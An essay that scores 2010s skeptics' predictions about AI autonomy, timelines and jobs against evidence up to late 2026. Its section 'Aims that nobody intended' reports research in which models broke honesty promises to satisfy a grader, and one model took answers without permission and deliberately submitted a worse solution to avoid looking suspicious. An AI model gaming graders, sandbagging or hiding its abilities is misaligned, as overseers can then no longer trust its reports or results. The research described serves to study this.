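A program can use language well and still need a person to choose every next step, and many skeptics of the 2010s expected AI to keep needing one. Their remarks mix two claims that require separate evidence: that AI would not carry out long tasks unaided, and that it would not have aims its makers did not give it. A car that drives itself across a continent to the address its passenger typed in works alone for days without any aim of its own. If a program cheats on a two-minute test to raise its score, it has an aim that nobody wanted, even though it works alone for only two minutes.

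### Chollet's argument, step by step

The most careful argument that AI would not work unaided for long is Chollet's 2017 essay on the Keras blog. It starts by explaining that a neural network receives each input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture, and that this list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each layer moves the points in a simple way, and together the layers produce one complicated movement. Chollet compared this to uncrumpling a ball of paper with many small finger movements.

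Training restricts what these movements can be. Engineers train a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's settings to reduce its errors. This works only if the movement is smooth, with no sudden jumps. The network also needs examples that lie close together, because a smooth curve through known points is a poor guide to what happens far from them.

Most computer programs are not smooth, meaning that a small change can abruptly alter what they do. A rule such as "refuse the payment if the balance is below zero" gives different answers for balances just above and just below zero, and one wrong character in the code can stop a whole product from starting. Chollet therefore expected that neural networks could learn few programs, and noted that even teaching a network to sort a list was "tremendously difficult".

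For this reason, he argued that programming and long-term planning were out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them". His codebase test, in which a model has to turn a product description into a working program, had the same basis. More layers and more data, he wrote, would only "superficially palliate" the problem.

Chollet also thought networks lacked "extreme generalization", the human ability to handle situations never met before. They had only "local generalization", meaning that they coped with inputs very close to their training examples. He argued that engineers can use physics to land a rocket on the moon in one or a few tries, while a network would need thousands or even millions of practice launches. He added that a network steering a human body through a city would need thousands of fatal accidents to learn to avoid cars, and would then have to relearn most of that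 in the next city.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

Engineers have since built agents, programs in which a language model chooses an action such as editing a file, sees the result, and chooses again. The best-known measurements of what they can do are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. It pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and then runs each agent on every task six times. From the results it fits a curve for each agent:

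P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes, and a and b are numbers that METR fits to the agent's results. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, which is t = 2^(a/b). For example, an agent with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁷ = 128 minutes. It would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about 26 minutes or less.

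| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The figures for 2026 are rough. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which was wide because the test had few tasks that long. Even so, the speed of progress surprised people whose job was to follow it. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January guess of 24 hours for the end of the year already felt "much too conservative" by early March.

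METR itself warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. The Astra figure comes from press coverage of that update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task the best models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

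*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), by an outside statistician, tests how much the time scale distorts apparent progress. It reanalyzes results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early progress is therefore less impressive than the chart suggests. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the usual assumption held up fairly well, and most of the growth since 2025 has been above 30 minutes.

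A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, based on how long they take people, not how long the agent runs by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a freelancer, not for an employee who knows the code. A horizon also isn't a sharp cutoff between tasks an agent can and can't do. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

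The more serious limitation is that most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. The November update added some that call for judgment, and there the models did worse. Asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relates. They also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on work that its own employees do. None met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

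Chollet said that programming itself was out of reach for AI, but it is where agents have improved most. A 2017 prediction that agents would struggle with vague, open-ended work would have held up well.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The largest tasks lie outside METR's tests. Bun, a popular set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, was written mostly in the programming language Zig until 2026. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. Sumner (2026) estimated in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that rewriting the 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude did it in 11 days in May 2026, for around $165,000 at the public price.

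Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, then had the model write them up as a guide. After a trial on three files, Sumner ran copies of Claude on all 1,448, up to about 64 at a time. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others, which saw only the finished changes, looked for mistakes. None of the code worked at first. Further rounds fixed the compiler errors and then the failing tests, until the new version passed Bun's whole test suite of roughly 60,000 tests, containing over a million checks.

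The port is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, and Sumner's team has fixed them all. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and so had a reason to present Claude well. But the code is in public use, and an outside programmer, Simon Willison, found an unreleased version of Bun in a copy of Anthropic's coding tool. Willison (2026) took this as support for Sumner's statement that the tool already ran on the Rust port.

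The port differed somewhat from Chollet's codebase test. The old code specified exactly what the new code should do, which no product description does, and the existing tests showed when the models had succeeded. Sumner also supplied much of the plan. When the copies began to disrupt one another's unsaved work, Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible, and for most of the 11 days watched the output and corrected the process. So the port is weak evidence about long-term planning but strong evidence about programming, since there was no Rust version of Bun on which the models could have been trained.

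METR's software tasks are closer to the codebase test, because an agent gets written instructions and has to produce working software. The tasks are smaller than a commercial product, but Chollet's claim was not about size. If a model can turn a description into a week's worth of working software, then programming is within reach of deep learning.

### Chollet's own test

Chollet later devised a series of tests called ARC, which measure how well a system handles puzzles it has not seen before. They are a good way to judge his 2017 argument because he built them to detect the kind of generalization he thought networks lacked. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Chollet had given a very similar example of extreme generalization in 2017, saying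 that people can learn a complex new video game with very little play.

People can solve all of these games. The best AI model scored 0.50% when the test launched (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Six months later ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

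The number of moves is better evidence about Chollet's argument than the scores are. If networks needed dense examples of every situation, a model might need far more trial and error than a person to finish a new game. ARC Prize expected something like this and thought efficiency would keep separating people from machines. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

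These games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks, and ARC Prize does not regard Astra as human-level AI. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model can adapt to any situation it meets. But Chollet wrote in 2017 that a network's behavior "quickly stops making sense" when inputs "differ even slightly" from its training data. A system with that weakness could not work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person.

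### Did he mean only the techniques of 2017?

Chollet's premises have held up better than his conclusion. Language models are still chains of smooth layers trained by gradient descent, but he was wrong to infer that such models could not program.

Part of the trouble with Chollet's argument is that a network can write a program for a task it cannot reliably do itself. For example, a network that cannot reliably sort a long list can still write and run a short program that does. Writing a program means turning one text into another, which is possible under Chollet's theory if the training examples lie close enough together. He judged that even millions of descriptions matched with codebases would be too far apart. But language models also learn from enormous amounts of other code, explanation and discussion, which turned out to supply much of what the matched pairs lack.

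Chollet also underestimated what repetition can do. A language model produces a small piece of text, adds it to what it has already written, and runs again on the longer text. Each run is smooth, but choosing one piece of text over another is a discrete step, and the model can store intermediate results in the text. Chollet had considered networks that run in a loop but thought them "extremely limited", partly because the ones he knew passed information as points in a continuous space rather than as symbols.

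Chollet's defenders can point to his phrase "current deep learning techniques" and to his sequel, *The future of deep learning*, which he posted on the Keras Blog a day after the first essay. There he looked forward to networks with access to loops, branches and "disk storage for long-term memory", combining learned intuition with the exact steps of ordinary software. An agent that keeps notes in a file and runs its own code fits that description fairly well. In one experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run code while it played, and Astra wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver and a tracker for moving patrols.

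Marcus had long urged the field to build systems that represent the world in symbols. Astra's notes on the ARC games record objects, rules and plans in an algebraic shorthand. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", though he wondered how robust the ability is.

Chollet has since emphasized a different limit more. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a trained model as a static database because engineers freeze its parameters before anyone uses it. By that standard, a system that adapts while working on a new problem goes beyond the deep learning he criticized.

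This defense holds for some of what Chollet wrote, but not for his forecast about programming. In the sequel he extended his concerns to "any form of machine learning, including unsupervised, self-supervised, and reinforcement learning". Today's models are trained by self-supervised learning, in which the text itself provides the right answers, and then by reinforcement learning. He also expected that training networks with built-in loops and other programming tools would be "far more tractable and useful than directly generating source code", but the approach that worked was having a network generate source code directly. The software around an agent is mostly generic code that passes along text and runs commands, while the network determines what to write and what to try next. By contrast, programmers wrote the search procedure in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by hand, which was why Chollet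 gave the network only part of the credit.

Chollet was right that memory and tools would matter. His claim that programming was out of reach regardless of data was proved wrong in less than a decade. His claim about long-term planning was wrong for tasks with a clear goal, but remains unsettled for work that mostly involves deciding on the goal.

### Aims that nobody intended

Etzioni's objection was about AI's aims rather than its ability. He wrote in 2014 that the frightening picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy" because it assumes that "a smart computer will create its own goals, and have its own will". He added, in a passage quoted on Marginal Revolution, that intelligence and free will are entirely different things. The same post quotes Littman, who dismissed "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us". He did worry about machines that do harm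 without a will of their own, such as trading programs that crash the economy or power grids that overreact to a fluctuation.

Ramez Naam, who compiled the post, also argued that companies have good reason not to build a self-driving car that might refuse to enter certain neighborhoods or ask for a raise, because nobody would want to buy one. His argument assumes that a machine gets unwanted aims only if somebody decides to put them there.

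*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) was a more formal statement. It was the first report from a Stanford project that plans to study AI's effects over a hundred years, and Etzioni was one of its 17 authors. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", they wrote, "nor are they likely to be developed in the near future".

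By 2026 researchers were looking for unintended aims in real models, and one candidate was satisfying the grader. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's work, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned high scores. Developers hope the model learns to do what users want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what users want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

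Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, then trained two copies of each version further on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

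An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In tests of coding style, later versions also followed what they believed the grader preferred more often, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and the company, changed comparatively little.

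The versions that Højmark and colleagues tested were not publicly available, and the effect was stronger on some tasks than on others. But they also collect signs of the same effect in other developers' models. Early in its training, one of Anthropic's models guessed what a grader would check and adjusted its answers to match. Another obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

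Etzioni's distinction still holds conceptually. Nothing here shows that an intelligent machine must develop a will of its own, and training rewarded the models' focus on graders. Bostrom could have accepted the distinction too. He argued in *Superintelligence* that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so people cannot count on an intelligent machine to share their goals.

Etzioni was wrong to draw reassurance from the distinction. In comparing AI with a calculator, he assumed that a machine could have only the purposes its makers chose. The o3 results are a direct counterexample, because OpenAI did not intend the model to put a grader's approval above a promise. Companies also deliberately built AI that is autonomous in the everyday sense of working without supervision, because such autonomy is useful.

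Littman's claim, as worded, has held up almost entirely. No computer has suddenly woken up, and the change in o3 came gradually over a training run. But the claim held up partly because it addressed the version of the worry that is easiest to dismiss. A machine can pursue the wrong aim without suddenly waking up, and his remark gave no reason to expect that machines wouldn't do this.

The Stanford panel worded its forecast best. A "self-sustaining" and "long-term" aim would have to persist from one task to the next without anyone renewing it, and the o3 experiments do not show that. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as something a model does in some settings and may not do in others. They also note that their definition covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect another objective. The second kind would be much closer to what the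 panel had in mind, but the researchers' method cannot distinguish between the two. Ten years on, the panel's forecast therefore looks right about long-term goals, though it would have misled a reader who took it to mean that machines would have no unintended aims.

Ng's remark about sentience can't be scored. He said that "most of the people I talk to" didn't think the field was on the path to sentience or consciousness. That may well be an accurate report of what his acquaintances thought in about 2015, but it gives no date by which to check it, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious. The evidence about agents doesn't help either way, because a program can work for a week or seek a grader's approval whether or not it feels anything.

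## Were they right that human-level AI was decades away?

Most forecasts that put human-level AI decades away gave dates in the 2030s or later. Researchers also made some shorter-term forecasts in the 2010s, and the clearest was about Go, a board game in which two players use black and white stones to surround territory.

### Go, and a forecast of ten years

*The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post, reprints part of Alan Levinovitz's May 2014 Wired article about a computer Go tournament in Tokyo. Go was then the only classic board game of its kind in which computers had no chance against the best human players. Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone had just beaten a professional, but only with a four-stone head start. When Levinovitz asked when a machine would win without a head start, Coulom said "I think maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought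 even ten years might be too optimistic.

Other leading programmers gave no date. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who had worked on a rival program called Fuego, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that July that programs would "eventually" play as well as the best humans. They rated the programs of that time as very strong amateurs and noted that progress had slowed.

On January 27, 2016, *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced that DeepMind's program of that name had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. The referee, Toby Manning, told Scientific American that he had expected Fan to win, and that Go players had thought a machine of professional strength was "another 10 years or so" away. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, whom Levinovitz had called perhaps the greatest living player, four games to one. This was 22 months after Coulom gave his ten-year estimate.

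That is a smaller mistake than it sounds. Suppose Coulom meant that there was an even chance of a win within ten years, and that the odds were the same in every year until it happened. He would then have given a win within 22 months a probability of

1 − 2^(−22/120) ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight. Events that unlikely happen fairly often, so a single one is weak evidence of bad judgment.

The programmers had also understood the obstacle. A chess program can judge a position largely by adding up the values of the pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on all the other stones. Schaeffer and colleagues thought it best to skip this judgment, so their program played out huge numbers of random games from a position and counted the wins. DeepMind trained one neural network to make the judgment that the Go specialists had given up on and another to suggest moves, then combined them with the same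 kind of search. A reader of the 2014 blog post had asked whether anyone had tried deep networks and reinforcement learning on Go. Another reader dismissed the idea as "buzzwords", and even the first did not expect it to match the best programs.

Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who helped build IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, correctly predicted when a computer would master Go but not how. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), he forecast that a machine would reach world-champion strength within ten years. He expected it to win by brute force, examining a trillion or more positions a second, and doubted that random games would matter much. AlphaGo, which fulfilled the forecast, used a search method that grew out of random games and examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

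Computer vision brought an even faster surprise. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that describing the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top", as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts. Poggio replied that the network only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He allowed that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong, and asked "How do you decide?" There was no agreed test for judging his forecast.

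These examples show that specialists can be wrong by many years about a problem they know well, which is a reason to be cautious about their dates for human-level AI, a much vaguer goal. Because the examples are memorable ones, they can't show how often skeptics underestimated the pace of progress.

### Etzioni's poll

In the month AlphaGo played Lee, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question poll to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni. Fellows are researchers whom the association has honored for sustained contributions, usually over at least ten years. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers wisdom and social skills as well as science, and asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Eighty fellows replied. AI Impacts reports their answers as percentages, which can be converted to numbers of people.

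| Answer | Share | Fellows | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | Came due in March 2026; it did not happen |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | Open until March 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | Wrong if it happens before March 2041 |
| Never | 25% | 20 | Wrong if it ever happens |

All 80 fellows were right about the first ten years. No AI system met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in March 2026, and none does now. But the fellows deserve little credit for this, because hardly anyone who disagreed with them had expected superintelligence by then either. The fellows' answers differed only about what would happen after those ten years, and it is too early to tell which of them were right.

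The poll also recorded votes rather than probabilities, so a fellow who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years could still choose "more than 25 years" as the most likely answer. Some researchers held similar views. Richard Sutton told The New Yorker in 2015 that human-level AI had a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10% chance of never arriving. If all 80 fellows had shared Sutton's view, the poll results might have been much the same.

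In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, found Etzioni's question ambiguous and its four answer options too coarse to support many conclusions. He also names some of the people who replied, including Rodney Brooks, Geoffrey Hinton, Google's Peter Norvig and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field who had told The New Yorker that AI was "eons away". Etzioni had evidently reached eminent people, although 113 of the 193 did not answer.

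### A distant date did not mean no concern

Etzioni published the results in September 2016 under a headline saying that the experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", a category that covered 92.5% of the answers. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reprints some of the fellows' comments he quoted. One fellow wrote "Centuries most likely. But not never." Another pointed out that researchers could write single-purpose programs that beat people, but that the world is not neatly divided into single-purpose problems.

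Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, yet he was one of the best-known scientists warning about the risk. Etzioni had counted that answer as evidence that experts saw no threat, although his poll never asked about threats. Dafoe and Russell argued that by the same logic people should ignore climate change. They added that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

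Russell was not alone. Bostrom thought that researchers' typical dates gave too little weight to late arrival. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) also predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued that work on the risks should begin at once because it would take several decades.

On the link between dates and worry, then, Dafoe and Russell had the better argument. They were less persuasive when they recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is possible, but they chose it knowing how it ended. Etzioni replied in November that he and his critics agreed that data was needed and that the media had distorted Bostrom's work.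 He wrote that "time will tell" on their remaining differences, and he apologized for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Andrew Ng also argued that human-level AI was far off, but he concluded that work on the problem would be useless for now, not that the problem was harmless. He repeated his comparison with overpopulation on Mars at a conference in San Francisco on March 9, 2016, hours after AlphaGo's first win against Lee. Higginbotham reports that Ng did not object to having a committee study killer robots, but said "I don't want to be on it".

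Ng's comparison assumes that advances in AI would be as easy to see coming as overpopulation on Mars, which could happen only after people had settled the planet and multiplied there for generations. The result in Seoul that day was a small piece of evidence against this assumption, since the leading experts on computer Go had not expected it until the 2020s.

### The survey Etzioni wanted to correct

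Etzioni had objected that Bostrom's main evidence on dates came from surveys of AI researchers. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out the largest of these in 2012 and 2013 and published it in 2016 as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Later surveys use the same term for machines that beat people at every task, which is much harder.

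Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 answered. They asked each person for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing.

| Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
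| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone (medians) | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Walsh's main criticism was that the sample leaned toward believers. The largest group had attended conferences for people trying to build general intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom had helped organize. This seems to have pulled the overall date forward by only about ten years, judging by the most cited authors, who gave 2050. Those authors also gave superintelligence an even chance of following within 30 years of HLMI. A typical member of that group would therefore have answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni, so Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's results did not contradict Bostrom's.

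Müller and Bostrom had also asked about the long-run effect of HLMI. The most cited authors gave, on average, an 8% chance that it would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and another 13% that it would be bad on balance. These figures come from only 29 people, but they are a more direct answer to Etzioni's headline than anything in his own poll.

The surveys differ most on "never". A quarter of Etzioni's fellows chose it, while only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said HLMI would never reach a 50% chance. Part of the gap probably comes from the harder target, and part from the wording. Müller and Bostrom told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Etzioni did not, so a fellow who expected a war or a ban to stop the research could reasonably answer "never". Wording has large effects in this field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*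 (2017) reported a 2016 survey in which two ways of asking about human-level AI produced dates more than 70 years apart.

Older polls collected by Müller and Bostrom give the skeptics some support. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long computers would take to show adult human-level intelligence. The most common answer was more than 50 years, which proved correct in 2022. Some of their colleagues had wrongly predicted 20 years. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 100 of 123 people thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Someone who knew this history in 2016 had good reason to distrust short forecasts.

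Walsh ran his own survey in early 2017, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among 200 AI researchers and 2065 among 101 roboticists. Among readers of a news website, most of them presumably not experts, it was 2039. Walsh concluded that the public might need to lower its expectations. Experts' dates have since moved toward the public's, but nobody knows yet which group was more accurate.

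### Hinton's dates

Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto group built the network that won ImageNet in 2012, has changed his forecast more visibly than anyone else of his standing. In 2015 he met Bostrom at a Royal Society conference in London and said, with a New Yorker reporter present, that he did not expect AI to reach human level for decades: "No sooner than 2070."

Hinton was worried even though he thought human-level AI was decades away. He told Bostrom that political systems would use AI "to terrorize people", and that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". When the reporter asked whether people could control such a machine, Hinton answered that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He thus had doubts about control at least eight years before he began warning the public.

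In a CBS interview published in March 2023, Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. By the time he left Google that May, he was describing his old estimate as "30 to 50 years or even longer", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google*. Both recollections are vaguer than the estimate he had given Bostrom, which was at least 55 years.

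Hinton gave two reasons for the change. The first was the speed of recent progress, which he thought people should project forward. The second, reported by Sara Brown for the MIT Sloan School of Management, was that he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. When CBS interviewed him again in April 2025, he put superintelligence 4 to 19 years away, with "a good chance" of 10 years or less, according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*. He said that AI had developed even faster than he expected, and pointed to agents that can act in the world. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than the human-level AI he had discussed in 2015, so his forecast moved by even more than the dates suggest.

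Hinton's old forecast has not failed, since 2070 is still far off, but the size of his revision suggests that he had been too confident. Forecasters who use probabilities consistently cannot expect new evidence to move their estimates in a particular direction. If they give an event probability p today, the chance that they will ever raise it to q or more is at most p/q. Suppose that "no sooner than 2070" left a 5% chance of an earlier date, and that "a good chance" meant at least 50%. Then at most one in ten consistent forecasters should ever need to make such a revision (0.05/0.50). Hinton may have been one of them, but many others revised their dates in the same direction, which makes it more likely that the field had been too sure of long timelines.

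### Forecasts in late 2026

Early in 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the available forecasts for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that prediction markets, and models based on the growth of computing power, pointed to general AI in the 2030s. Some credible forecasters, including heads of AI companies, expected it within one to four years. In the most recent large survey of researchers that Sarma and colleagues knew of, respondents gave HLMI in the harder sense an even chance of arriving by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. But they answered in 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work.

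Individual forecasts from November 2026 range widely.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback | "A high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | About a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |

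Christiano spoke at a lecture series in Toronto named after Hinton, which Forbes Australia covered in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He gave no number for "high", and a takeover is different from the arrival of human-level AI, though it would presumably require very capable systems. Patel's forecast is also a change from earlier in the year, when he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he gives AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. Erdil's figures come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published the same month.

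If Patel is right, the 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years" will be wrong by more than a decade, and Etzioni's forecast of no human-level AI before about 2035 will fail too. Erdil is the most cautious of the three, yet his median for full automation also falls just before March 2041, when the fellows' 25 years end. Only the 2023 survey implies that the fellows are more likely right than wrong. So far, none of the skeptics' dated forecasts about human-level AI has failed, but people who follow the subject closely no longer consider "decades" a safe answer.

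### What would settle the open answers

Superintelligence before March 2041 would refute the prediction of "more than 25 years". To apply Bostrom's definition, judges would need to fix a list of fields in advance, including some that no exam covers, such as running a company or settling a dispute. They could then compare the system's work with that of the best people in each field, without knowing which was which. The system would count as superintelligent if its work was clearly better in nearly all of them.

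The systems of late 2026 would not pass, because they remain much weaker at open-ended work than at tasks with checkable answers. If that gap persisted into the early 2030s, the majority of the fellows would have reason to be confident. Rapid improvement in open-ended work would count against their prediction long before 2041.

Sarma and colleagues propose two other signs that long timelines need revising: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. The first may be close. GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week, and time horizons have been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that trend holds, they would reach four weeks by about April 2027, though only for tasks with clear instructions and at a 50% success rate.

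Etzioni published his own list of warning signs in early 2020, which the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarizes. The list included AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success on limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. Researchers at his institute had already reached 90% on the standard schemas in November 2019, so one of the signs had arguably appeared before he published the list. The systems that passed that test were nowhere near human level, which shows that a single sign can be weak evidence.

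Twenty fellows answered "never", which a single superintelligent machine would disprove. If no such machine exists in 2041, or even in 2100, that will fit "centuries most likely" just as well as "never", so it won't prove them right. A lasting worldwide ban could also make their answer true without showing that they were right about how hard the problem is.

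## Were they right about jobs?

A machine can put people out of work without reaching human level, as long as it does enough of what an employer pays for, cheaply enough. A researcher could therefore expect little from AI in general and still expect many people to lose their jobs to it, as Andrew Ng did.

In the March 2016 talk where he compared killer robots to overpopulation on Mars, Ng also said AI "will replace jobs in the next couple of years." Higginbotham adds that Ng foresaw a painful period of retraining. He suggested a basic income or, if the United States wasn't ready for one, paying people to study. A year later, he said at the Stanford Graduate School of Business that AI was "extremely limited" compared with human intelligence but would be "in direct competition with a lot of people for jobs." He complained that hype about evil AI was covering up this more serious problem.

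Ng's 2016 forecast had a deadline of about 2018 but was so vague that a single lost job would fulfill it. If he meant losses large enough to show up in national figures, he was wrong, since US unemployment fell from about 5% to about 4% in those two years.

Other people combined the two views differently. Rodney Brooks expected AI to advance slowly and to take few jobs soon. Geoffrey Hinton expected fast progress and said one profession should stop training recruits. At a January 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, many attendees took powerful AI seriously but were relaxed about jobs. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) reports that a lot of them wanted to solve unemployment by teaching West Virginia truck drivers to code. AI agents have since improved more at programming than at any other work.

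### Where the 47% came from

Much of the argument about jobs went back to an estimate in Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computers. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne began by labeling the 70 occupations about which they felt most confident. They asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do the work, given enough data, and labeled an occupation 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks and 0 if not.

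To extend these labels to 702 occupations, they used O\*NET, a database that describes what American jobs involve. Nine of its ratings measure things that Frey and Osborne expected computers to find hard: handling objects, especially in cramped spaces, being creative, and dealing with people. A statistical model learned how the ratings related to the 70 labels. It then gave every occupation a score, f, and converted the score into a probability:

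P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^−f)

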